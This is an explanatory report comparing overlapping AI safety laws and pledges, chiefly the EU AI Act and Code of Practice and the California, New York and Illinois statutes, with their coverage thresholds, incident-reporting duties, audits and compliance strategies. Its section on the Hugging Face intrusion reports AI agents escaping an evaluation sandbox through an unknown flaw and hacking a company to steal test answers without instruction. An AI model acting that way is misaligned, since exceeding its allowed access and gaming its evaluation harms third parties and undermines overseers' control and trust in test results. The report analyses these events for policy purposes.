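# Compliance with Overlapping International AI Safety Standards

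## What are overlapping AI safety standards, and what counts as compliance?

AI safety standards are the laws, codes, treaties and public pledges that set out what a developer or a state must do to limit harm from AI systems. They range from statutes that carry fines to unenforceable promises that companies make at summits. (Documents from engineering bodies such as ISO are technical standards, a separate category.) Governments and companies have added safety standards every year since 2023 and have seldom withdrawn old ones, so several standards often apply to the same conduct by the same company.

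Two standards overlap when they apply to the same actor and the same conduct at the same time. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 concerns AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The act may well apply to a company that also falls under California's law on catastrophic risk, but the two laws do not overlap because they regulate different conduct. Parallel commitments are separate promises that an actor makes on one subject in different forums, none of which replaces another.

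### What applies to one developer

In December 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells in Europe and across the United States. It is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Two of the European and American laws on such models are already in force.

The first law is the EU AI Act. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk. A 2025 Code of Practice explains how. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The second law is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a document on how they assess and limit severe risks), follow it, and report serious incidents.

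The final text of New York's RAISE Act dates from March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may write further rules under it. It has two tiers and puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", according to the law firm Davis Polk. OpenAI is in that tier.

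Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in two stages, and lawyers disagree about which provisions start when. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, most provisions start in January 2027 and only the framework and audit duties start in January 2028. National Law Review puts incident reporting and whistleblower protection in 2028 as well. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports the earlier date for incident reports, because the 2028 date appears in the clauses on frameworks and audits but not in the section on incident reports. In any case, from January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee.

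The remaining standards depend on OpenAI keeping its promises. In Seoul in May 2024 it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they set themselves. It has also reported to the OECD under the G7's Hiroshima code and agreed to let American and British government institutes test its models. The newest pledge is the Paris Call of November 9, 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted ten companies among its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta did not sign. The ten companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared limits on risk.

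### What applies to states

Most of what states have agreed about AI safety is political rather than legal. The G7 governments issued the Hiroshima code, and international summits since Bletchley Park in 2023 have produced declarations that create no legal duties. Newsday (2026) reported that at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, President Macron urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails.

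In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, neither of which can bind a state. Concern about duplication predates both. The Paris summit declaration of February 2025, in a copy from France's Gendarmerie nationale, backed the dialogue and the panel and, in the same passage, called for existing efforts to complement one another.

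The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier soft-law instruments because it legally binds the states that ratify it. But ratification has stalled. The Council of Europe counted 21 signatories in June 2026, but in late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed only one ratification, by the European Union on May 15, 2026. A Council of Europe leaflet includes "all G7 members" among the signatories, which is correct only if France, Germany and Italy count through the EU's signature, since none of them is listed separately.

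The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The EU is not a member state, so it does not count toward those three. Four more ratifications are needed, and even if all four arrived this month, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027.

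A signature has some legal effect in the meantime. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, cites Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. It also uses the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term for the AI convention, "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a treaty in form but for now works mainly as a signal.

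China has started a separate initiative. According to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the number later rose to 38. Its tasks are sharing technology and coordinating national strategies, which relate only marginally to AI safety.

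| Standard | Date | Members or scope | Legal force | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted June 2024 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Binding; fines up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Model rules apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Providers that sign | Voluntary route to meeting the Act | In use |
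| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties for revenue above $500 million | Binding; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025, final text March 2026 | Two tiers; same revenue line | Binding; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 6, 2026 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Binding; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 |
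| Hiroshima code | October 2023 | G7; developers may report | Voluntary | OECD runs the reporting |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Voluntary | Standing |
| Testing agreements | From 2024 | Single companies with a US or UK institute | Voluntary | In use |
| Paris Call | November 9, 2026 | Six states, ten companies; not the US or China | Voluntary | New |
| G7 and summit declarations | From 2023 | Differs each time | Political | Standing |
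| Council of Europe convention | Opened September 5, 2024 | 21 signatories | Binding after ratification and entry into force | One ratification; not in force |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 2025 | UN member states | Discussion and advice | Under way |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 16, 2026 | 38 signatories | Founding treaty | Russia's approval took effect November 26, 2026 |

### Scope, depth, implementation, compliance, effectiveness

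Signing an agreement or passing a law settles little by itself, and international lawyers use separate terms for what may follow. One duty in the Illinois law shows how much these outcomes can differ. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.

Scope is the range of actors, models and risks that a standard covers. The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, large or small, but only to four kinds of incident. One is the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where the theft "results in death or bodily injury".

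A standard's depth is how much more it requires an actor to do than the actor would have done anyway. The usual source for the idea is a 1996 article by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*. The 72-hour rule is deep for a company that would otherwise have kept its incidents private, but has no depth for one that already tells the authorities within three days. Overlap makes depth harder to measure because what a company "would have done anyway" includes what other standards already make it do. New York's law also sets a 72-hour deadline, so once that law is in force, the Illinois rule adds little for a developer in both states except a second recipient for its reports.

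Implementation means the steps that put a commitment into effect, which here are naming a responsible officer, training staff, and writing a procedure. Compliance means conduct that matches the requirement, for whatever reason. A developer can take all these steps and still breach the requirement by waiting a week to report an incident. Another developer may have no procedure and comply for years because it has no incidents to report.

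A standard is effective to the extent that it reduces the problem it addresses. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt. Unless one of the law's other three categories applies, the developer can comply without reporting the theft, even though the danger has grown. A developer that reports a deadly incident on the fifth day violates the law, but the state may pass such reports on to the federal government. If a warning then leads other companies to fix the same flaw, the law has made people safer even though the report was late.

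Much compliance requires no change in behavior, because the actor already does what is required. Illinois accepts a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, as the transparency report it requires, so a company whose card already contains the listed information can comply without changing it. States also comply this way. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, a law it had adopted before the convention opened for signature.

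What counts as compliance also depends on who writes the requirement. The Illinois law lists ten subjects that a safety framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but each developer sets those thresholds itself. A developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework. Two companies can therefore both comply while accepting quite different levels of danger, and the one with the stricter framework is easier to catch in a breach. From 2028, auditors will check whether developers have "substantially complied", which is a soft test. The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code have no court or auditor with legal powers to enforce them, so outsiders who call a company compliant are giving their own reading of a loosely worded text.

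### Four ways two standards can relate

Two standards can be identical, nested, partly overlapping or in conflict. Comparing them one requirement at a time is usually better than comparing whole documents, because two laws may match on one requirement and differ on another.

Identical requirements are common among the American states. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. New York also amended its act to adopt a revenue threshold that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls "identical to the one in CA SB-53". DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, but a developer still has to file with three different agencies.

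One requirement is nested in another when meeting the larger one also meets the smaller. California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois requires broadly the same and adds a yearly independent audit, so a developer that complies in Illinois has done most or all of what California requires on frameworks, but one that complies in California would still need the audit to comply in Illinois. Legislators sometimes write this relation into law with a recognition clause. For example, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, as introduced, would have treated a developer with a suitable safety protocol as compliant with one of its duties if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

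The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 overlap only in part. Both require the largest developers to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. But the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of California's, and it has no revenue test, so the EU law can cover a mid-sized European developer that SB 53 does not. The EU also requires a copyright policy, while SB 53 does not.

Two standards strictly conflict when an actor cannot obey one without breaking the other. Newsday reported that the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models in June 2026. If a developer under such an order had promised a British institute access to one of the barred models before release, and the order made no exception, the developer would have to break either the promise or the order.

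People often use "conflict" for something milder, a dispute over who may set the rules. President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order is addressed to federal agencies, so a developer can comply with SB 53 without disobeying it. WSGR Data Advisor reported that by July 2026 the federal government had challenged neither the California law nor the New York one, but it described the Illinois law as more exposed to challenge because of the audits.

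### The idea of a regime complex

Political scientists call a set of rules like this a regime complex. The term comes from *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), in which Kal Raustiala and David Victor defined it as an array of partly overlapping institutions, without a hierarchy, that govern one issue. Their example was the ownership of plant genetic material. An undertaking at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had treated that material as a common heritage, open to all. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity gave each state rights over the resources on its own territory, and trade agreements obliged their members to protect plant breeders' intellectual property. Each arrangement had its own members and meetings, and none took precedence over the others.

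They expected that rules made elsewhere would always limit what negotiators could agree, that states would take a question to the forum where they expected the best answer, and that when two texts did not fit together, governments would tend to leave the wording vague and work out the contradiction as they put the rules into practice. By the time Karen Alter and Raustiala returned to the subject in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (2018), scholars had found the pattern in many other fields. Alter and Raustiala stressed that a complex must include more than one international agreement or authority, and that without a ranking nobody has the final say on which rule prevails.

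The international rules on AI fit this description fairly well. They have different but overlapping memberships, and none ranks above the others. New rules are added to the old ones. For example, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting and a Security Council session as groundwork, but replaces none of them. It commits its signatories to a common framework "building on existing frameworks".

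Scholars disagree more about how informative the label is. *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (Huw Roberts and colleagues, 2024) called the AI complex weak and argued for strengthening it rather than founding a large new institution. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, 2020) concluded that whether a single body would do better depends on its design, since a badly built central institution could be worse than fragmentation.

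The idea of a regime complex is harder to apply to domestic law, because Raustiala and Victor were writing about international institutions and SB 53 is a state statute. The American state laws look like a small regime complex when considered on their own. None outranks another, and an earlier, engrossed text of the Illinois bill, on the Illinois General Assembly's website, makes its duties cumulative with those under any other law. But they are all subordinate to federal law, just as the EU's Code of Practice is subordinate to the AI Act. Congress could override SB 53 or a court could strike it down, whereas no legislature or court has that power over the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code.

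## Where do the standards agree, and where do they differ?

Most AI safety standards require developers to produce the same few documents. They differ much more over which companies and models they cover and which events are serious enough to report. In August 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine texts. Three are state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Two are pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and one is California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The other three are the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency law that Anthropic proposed.

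### Four shared duties

All nine texts require developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with sensitive parts removed), assess whether their models have dangerous capabilities, and take measures against the risks they find. Several other duties appear in nearly all of the texts. Only Anthropic's proposal lacks rules on protecting model weights, and only RAISE and the Seoul commitments lack whistleblower protection.

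The agreement is weaker than this count suggests, because only three of the nine texts are laws. The sample also leaves out China, although *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025.

CSIS thinks the similarities are more likely to come from the small group of people who worked on several of the texts than from other governments copying the EU. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The same few companies also lobbied in each jurisdiction.

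After California settled on a law that mostly requires disclosure, legislators in New York and Massachusetts quickly revised their bills to be more like it. A draft federal bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, includes the same core duties and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

### Which developers and models the laws cover

SB 53, RAISE and the Massachusetts bill place duties only on developers. Illinois and Michigan add duties for the outside auditors who check developers. The EU AI Act covers model providers and places light transparency duties on companies that fine-tune someone else's model. SB 1047 would have gone furthest by also covering the operators of large computing clusters.

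The laws mostly sort models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models that reach 10²³ operations have basic duties on technical documentation and copyright. At 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can also classify a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Office can exempt a provider whose model is above that threshold.

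California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and describe their risk assessments.

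Under SB 53, a frontier developer below the $500 million revenue line must still report critical safety incidents. However, the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote names only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without risking that fine. CSIS mistakenly merges these two tiers and treats the revenue line as a condition for any coverage. It also gives SB 53's start date as January 2027, a year late.

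#### A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose a company offers a model in both the EU and California, and training it took 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is five times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and half the threshold in California's SB 53. In the EU, the company must meet the full set of duties, whatever its revenue, unless the AI Office exempts it. SB 53 does not apply to the company if it has never started training a larger model.

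The answer in California is less obvious if the same company once trained another model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $2 billion a year, which makes it a large frontier developer. SB 53 ties its main duties to frontier models, not to everything that a frontier developer makes. The developer's safety framework has to cover its "frontier models", a transparency report is due when it releases a new frontier model, and it must report an incident that pertains "to one or more of its frontier models". The company therefore has these duties for its larger model. It can release the smaller one without a transparency report, and it need not tell California about an incident that involves only that model. SB 53 does not require the safety framework to cover smaller models, though the company may choose to include them.

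Many models seem to fall between the European and Californian thresholds. CSIS relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 put three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By those estimates, all of these models would fall in the EU's highest class, but SB 53's main duties would apply to only the three largest.

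CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. Kodama and Chen also name Google and Anthropic. Estimates for released models can't establish which companies are covered, because a single unreleased or even unfinished model is enough to make a company a frontier developer.

Legislators knew that a fixed threshold might miss dangerous models. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as those SB 1047 covered. SB 53 contains a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier draft would have had the attorney general propose such additions to the legislature, but the final law dropped this.

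Other bills used spending thresholds instead. Michigan's would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. An earlier version of New York's bill had a similar rule for distilled models (small models that learn from the output of larger ones), but its sponsors removed it before the final text.

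### Which risks count

The American texts all cover cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. SB 53 added a model's escape from its developer's control, and the New York, Illinois and Massachusetts texts followed. The EU Code also covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it adds harmful manipulation. A developer could therefore complete every risk assessment that California requires without checking whether its model can manipulate people on a large scale.

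The standards differ more in how they define a disaster. The state laws apply the term "catastrophic risk" only to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The EU requires developers to report "serious incidents", and a single death can qualify as one.

Suppose a paying customer used a chatbot in the ordinary way to plan an attack that killed 40 people and did $900 million in damage. Both figures are below California's thresholds, so SB 53 would probably not require a report unless the model had escaped its developer's control, deceived the developer or been running on stolen weights. The EU Code would require the developer to report the deaths within ten days.

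### Deadlines for reporting an incident

The EU Code sets its deadlines by type of harm, while the states mostly use a single deadline for a short list of incidents. The table uses Kodama and Chen's summaries of the EU and California rules.

| Event | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No separate category | No separate category |
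| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | 15 days, but only for access to weights that leads to death or injury | 72 hours, same condition |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 15 days if it follows from loss of control, access to weights or a catastrophe | 72 hours, same conditions |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days for injuries with the causes above, or for a catastrophe | 72 hours, same conditions |
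| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | No separate category | 15 days if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 72 hours, same condition |
| A reportable incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, according to CSIS |

The text of the Illinois act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the same figure. CSIS gives 15 days, the same as California's deadline, but its analysis ends in June 2026, before the governor signed the bill, so it may describe an earlier version.

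CSIS also says that the EU gives developers more time to report incidents than most of the American texts do. The EU does allow more time than New York, but it allows less than California for deaths, cybersecurity breaches and damage to infrastructure.

Incident reports also differ. California's go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Companies that have signed the EU Code must send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, to make companies less reluctant to report.

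The two voluntary codes set no deadlines. The Seoul commitments include no clear duty to report incidents, and the Hiroshima code includes only a request that developers work toward sharing information about them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from agents running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model.

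*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block such activity in public products and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test's answers. As far as anyone knows, no human had instructed them to do this.

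#### California

State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If it had, OpenAI would have had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm. Unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model both count only if someone dies or is injured. A catastrophe counts only if it exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it was none of these three.

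That leaves deception, which requires no injury. An incident is reportable if a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only under two further conditions. It must happen outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena took these elements one at a time:

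- **Deception.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which may be deceptive. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
- **The test.** OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, so this condition was arguably met.
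- **Catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest element to satisfy. The agents had shown strong hacking skills, but a break-in with little damage is a long way from mass casualties.

They concluded in July that the duty to report was doubtful, and the officials' later statement settled the matter in practice. They did not discuss the further condition that at least one of the two models had to be a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

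The definition fails here mainly because it focuses on harm that has already occurred. Governments would hear about a disaster with 50 victims anyway. They are much less likely to hear about an escape that does little damage, although it may reveal more about what could go wrong next. Only the deception category might have covered such an escape, but a company often cannot tell whether its model was deceptive until it has investigated. Arnold and Llerena argue that this order is wrong because a report is meant to start the investigation.

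#### New York and Illinois

Neither law was in force in July, and the governor of Illinois had signed SB 315 ten days before Hugging Face's announcement. Both laws use California's definition, so the same intrusion would probably not be reportable in either state in 2027. Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that none of the escapes reported so far had clearly met the definition. In 2027, both states will require qualifying incidents to be reported within 72 hours.

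Identical wording lets developers use one legal analysis for all three states, but it also leaves the same gap in all three laws. A recognition clause, which lets compliance with one standard count toward another, would not close the gap, because none of the three states imposes the missing duty.

#### The European Union

European Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organizations, had each informed them before the incidents became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It is less clear whether the law required this. The AI Act obliges providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), doesn't mention cybersecurity, but it does cover death or serious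 harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, requires serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days. If OpenAI learned of its models' role on July 16 or later, any notice it sent before its public statement on July 21 was on time. Commission guidelines also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding, and they think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the intrusion. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

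Another difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a lawyer could argue that the unreleased model fell outside the Act. The argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Office was also investigating Anthropic and that lawyers contested the Act's reach. In the later RubyGems incident, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

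The EU rules still worked better than the American ones in July. A regulator learned of the intrusion from the company before the public did and had a legal basis for asking questions, though lawyers dispute how far it extends. It helped that the EU's list of reportable events differed from the one the three states share.

#### The US federal government

Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such escapes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately and assigned an official to design a reporting process.

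On October 16 three federal agencies published voluntary practices that define an incident much more broadly than SB 53 does. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their definition of a "control incident", which occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion seems to fit this definition easily. The practices also define a near miss as a control incident that was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen.

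### California's plans to widen the definition

In August 2026, OpenAI itself asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposed wording closely matches what had happened at Hugging Face, so it might not cover other kinds of escape, such as an agent making unauthorized payments.

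In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reporting duty, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On the same day GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended covering near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposed independent investigations of the most serious cases. The EU does not require such investigations either.

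The agencies' November report recommends broader incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The legislature, which returns on December 7, would have to pass these changes. If it does, and New York and Illinois keep their present wording, the three states will no longer share a definition, and California's deadline will go from the longest of the three to the shortest.

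A wider definition would require companies to file more reports while they were still trying to contain an incident, and a badly designed reporting duty could discourage them from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a short notice at the start and provide the details once the situation is under control. They would also let companies report less urgent events periodically and in aggregate.

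In the same week as the recommendations, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he alleged public nuisance and unfair competition and called the attack one of 80 known incidents. A developer can therefore face a lawsuit over an incident it had no duty to report under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

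### Withholding or shutting down a model

The Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky goes further than any of the state laws. An earlier version of RAISE would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, but legislators removed that provision. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but none of the later state bills that CSIS compared included this requirement.

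CSIS gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations. Restricting access was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but CSIS notes that no authority could have required it, and that another company might have released the model. The EU has had stronger powers since August 2, 2026, when its AI Office became able to demand corrective measures and recall models.

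CSIS concluded in the summer that the shutdown requirement had lost support, but California's November report proposes a stronger version. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court.

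### Outside evaluation

The standards differ most visibly on whether someone other than the developer must check the developer's work. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, and its law is the first in the US to do so. California requires large developers only to disclose how they use outside assessors, so a company that uses none can comply by disclosing that. New York's final text takes the same approach. Legislators added mandatory outside assessment to California's SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

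Companies that sign the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test each new systemic-risk model, which the EU AI Act does not require. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. Developers can skip the outside test if the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator. AI companies objected that the requirement went beyond the Act, while Bengio argued that they should not "grade their own homework".

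The Illinois and EU rules, which CSIS discusses together as third-party evaluation, concern different things. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has substantially complied with its obligations, while an evaluator under the EU Code tests what a model can do. A developer could pass the Illinois audit by faithfully following a weak safety framework, even if an EU evaluator would find its model dangerous. A company that ignores its own procedures could also fail the audit even if its model is safe. A company that operates in both places will need both checks.

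In all of these systems, the developer normally chooses and pays the people who check it. Rif Saurous, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues. California's November report recommends licensing auditors and revoking the licenses of those who lose their independence. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself, which would go beyond both the Illinois law and the EU Code.

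## How do developers organise compliance with several standards?

A developer that has to satisfy several standards has four options. It can follow the strictest rule everywhere, so that one practice satisfies every regulator. It can keep separate documents or products for each jurisdiction. It can accept only part of a voluntary standard, or none of it, and meet any underlying legal duty some other way. Or it can withhold a product from a market where compliance costs too much. A developer can also combine these options, for example by testing a model once and writing a different report for each regulator.

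### When one global practice is cheaper

Suppose a developer must satisfy two jurisdictions, A and B. It saves money by adopting one global practice if:

cost of meeting A and B together < cost of meeting A alone + cost of meeting B alone + cost of keeping the two versions apart

The left side includes any harm to the developer from applying a rule where no law requires it, such as losing customers who dislike the stricter product or taking on extra legal risk. The last term on the right covers duplicated work, such as maintaining a second version and checking which customers should get it.

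The table applies this to a safety test on a single model and to a published report. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented costs, in millions of dollars | Safety test | Published report |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting A alone | 4 | 0.30 |
| Meeting B alone | 5 | 0.40 |
| Keeping the versions apart | 20 | 0.05 |
| **Total for separate versions** | **29** | **0.75** |
| **Meeting both together** | **6** | **1.10** |

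In the testing example, both jurisdictions require tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. A also requires a test for loss of control, and B requires one for manipulation. A developer with one model runs the shared tests once and pays $6 million in total. Keeping the two jurisdictions fully separate would cost $29 million, mostly to train and maintain a second model. Even if the second model cost nothing, the developer would pay $9 million, which is still more than the $6 million for one global set of tests.

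The report is easy to divide because a second version is only another document. Writing one report for both jurisdictions would cost $0.6 million, which is $0.15 million less than writing two. But authorities in A could then enforce promises that only B requires, and the developer expects this to cost another $0.5 million, so it publishes two reports. A single report would be cheaper if the added legal risk were below $0.15 million, so two sensible companies could make different choices.

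Whether a developer should serve a market at all depends on the revenue it expects there. In the testing example, a developer that already complies in A pays $2 million more to comply in B. It should withhold the model from B only if it expects to earn less than $2 million there.

### Bradford's Brussels effect

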